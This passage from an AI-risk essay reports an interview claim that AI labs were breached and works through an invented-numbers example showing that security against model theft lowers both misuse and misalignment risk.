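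Theft of a model could increase the risks of both misuse and misalignment. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms, and that fixing the weaknesses would take months. A thief could misuse a stolen model in an attack, but Christiano was more worried that theft would make it impossible to slow down AI development. If a rival state had the same technology, a company that saw its own models becoming dangerous might feel unable to pause.

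Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance each year that someone steals a leading model. Without a theft, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.5% from misuse and 1% from misalignment. With a theft, they are 2% and 3%. The overall yearly chances are then 0.65% for misuse and 1.2% for misalignment. A security rule that halved the chance of theft would lower them to 0.575% and 1.1%, removing 0.075 percentage points of misuse risk and 0.1 points of misalignment risk. An analyst who counted only misuse would credit the rule with less than half of its benefit, and might reject a rule that was worth its cost.
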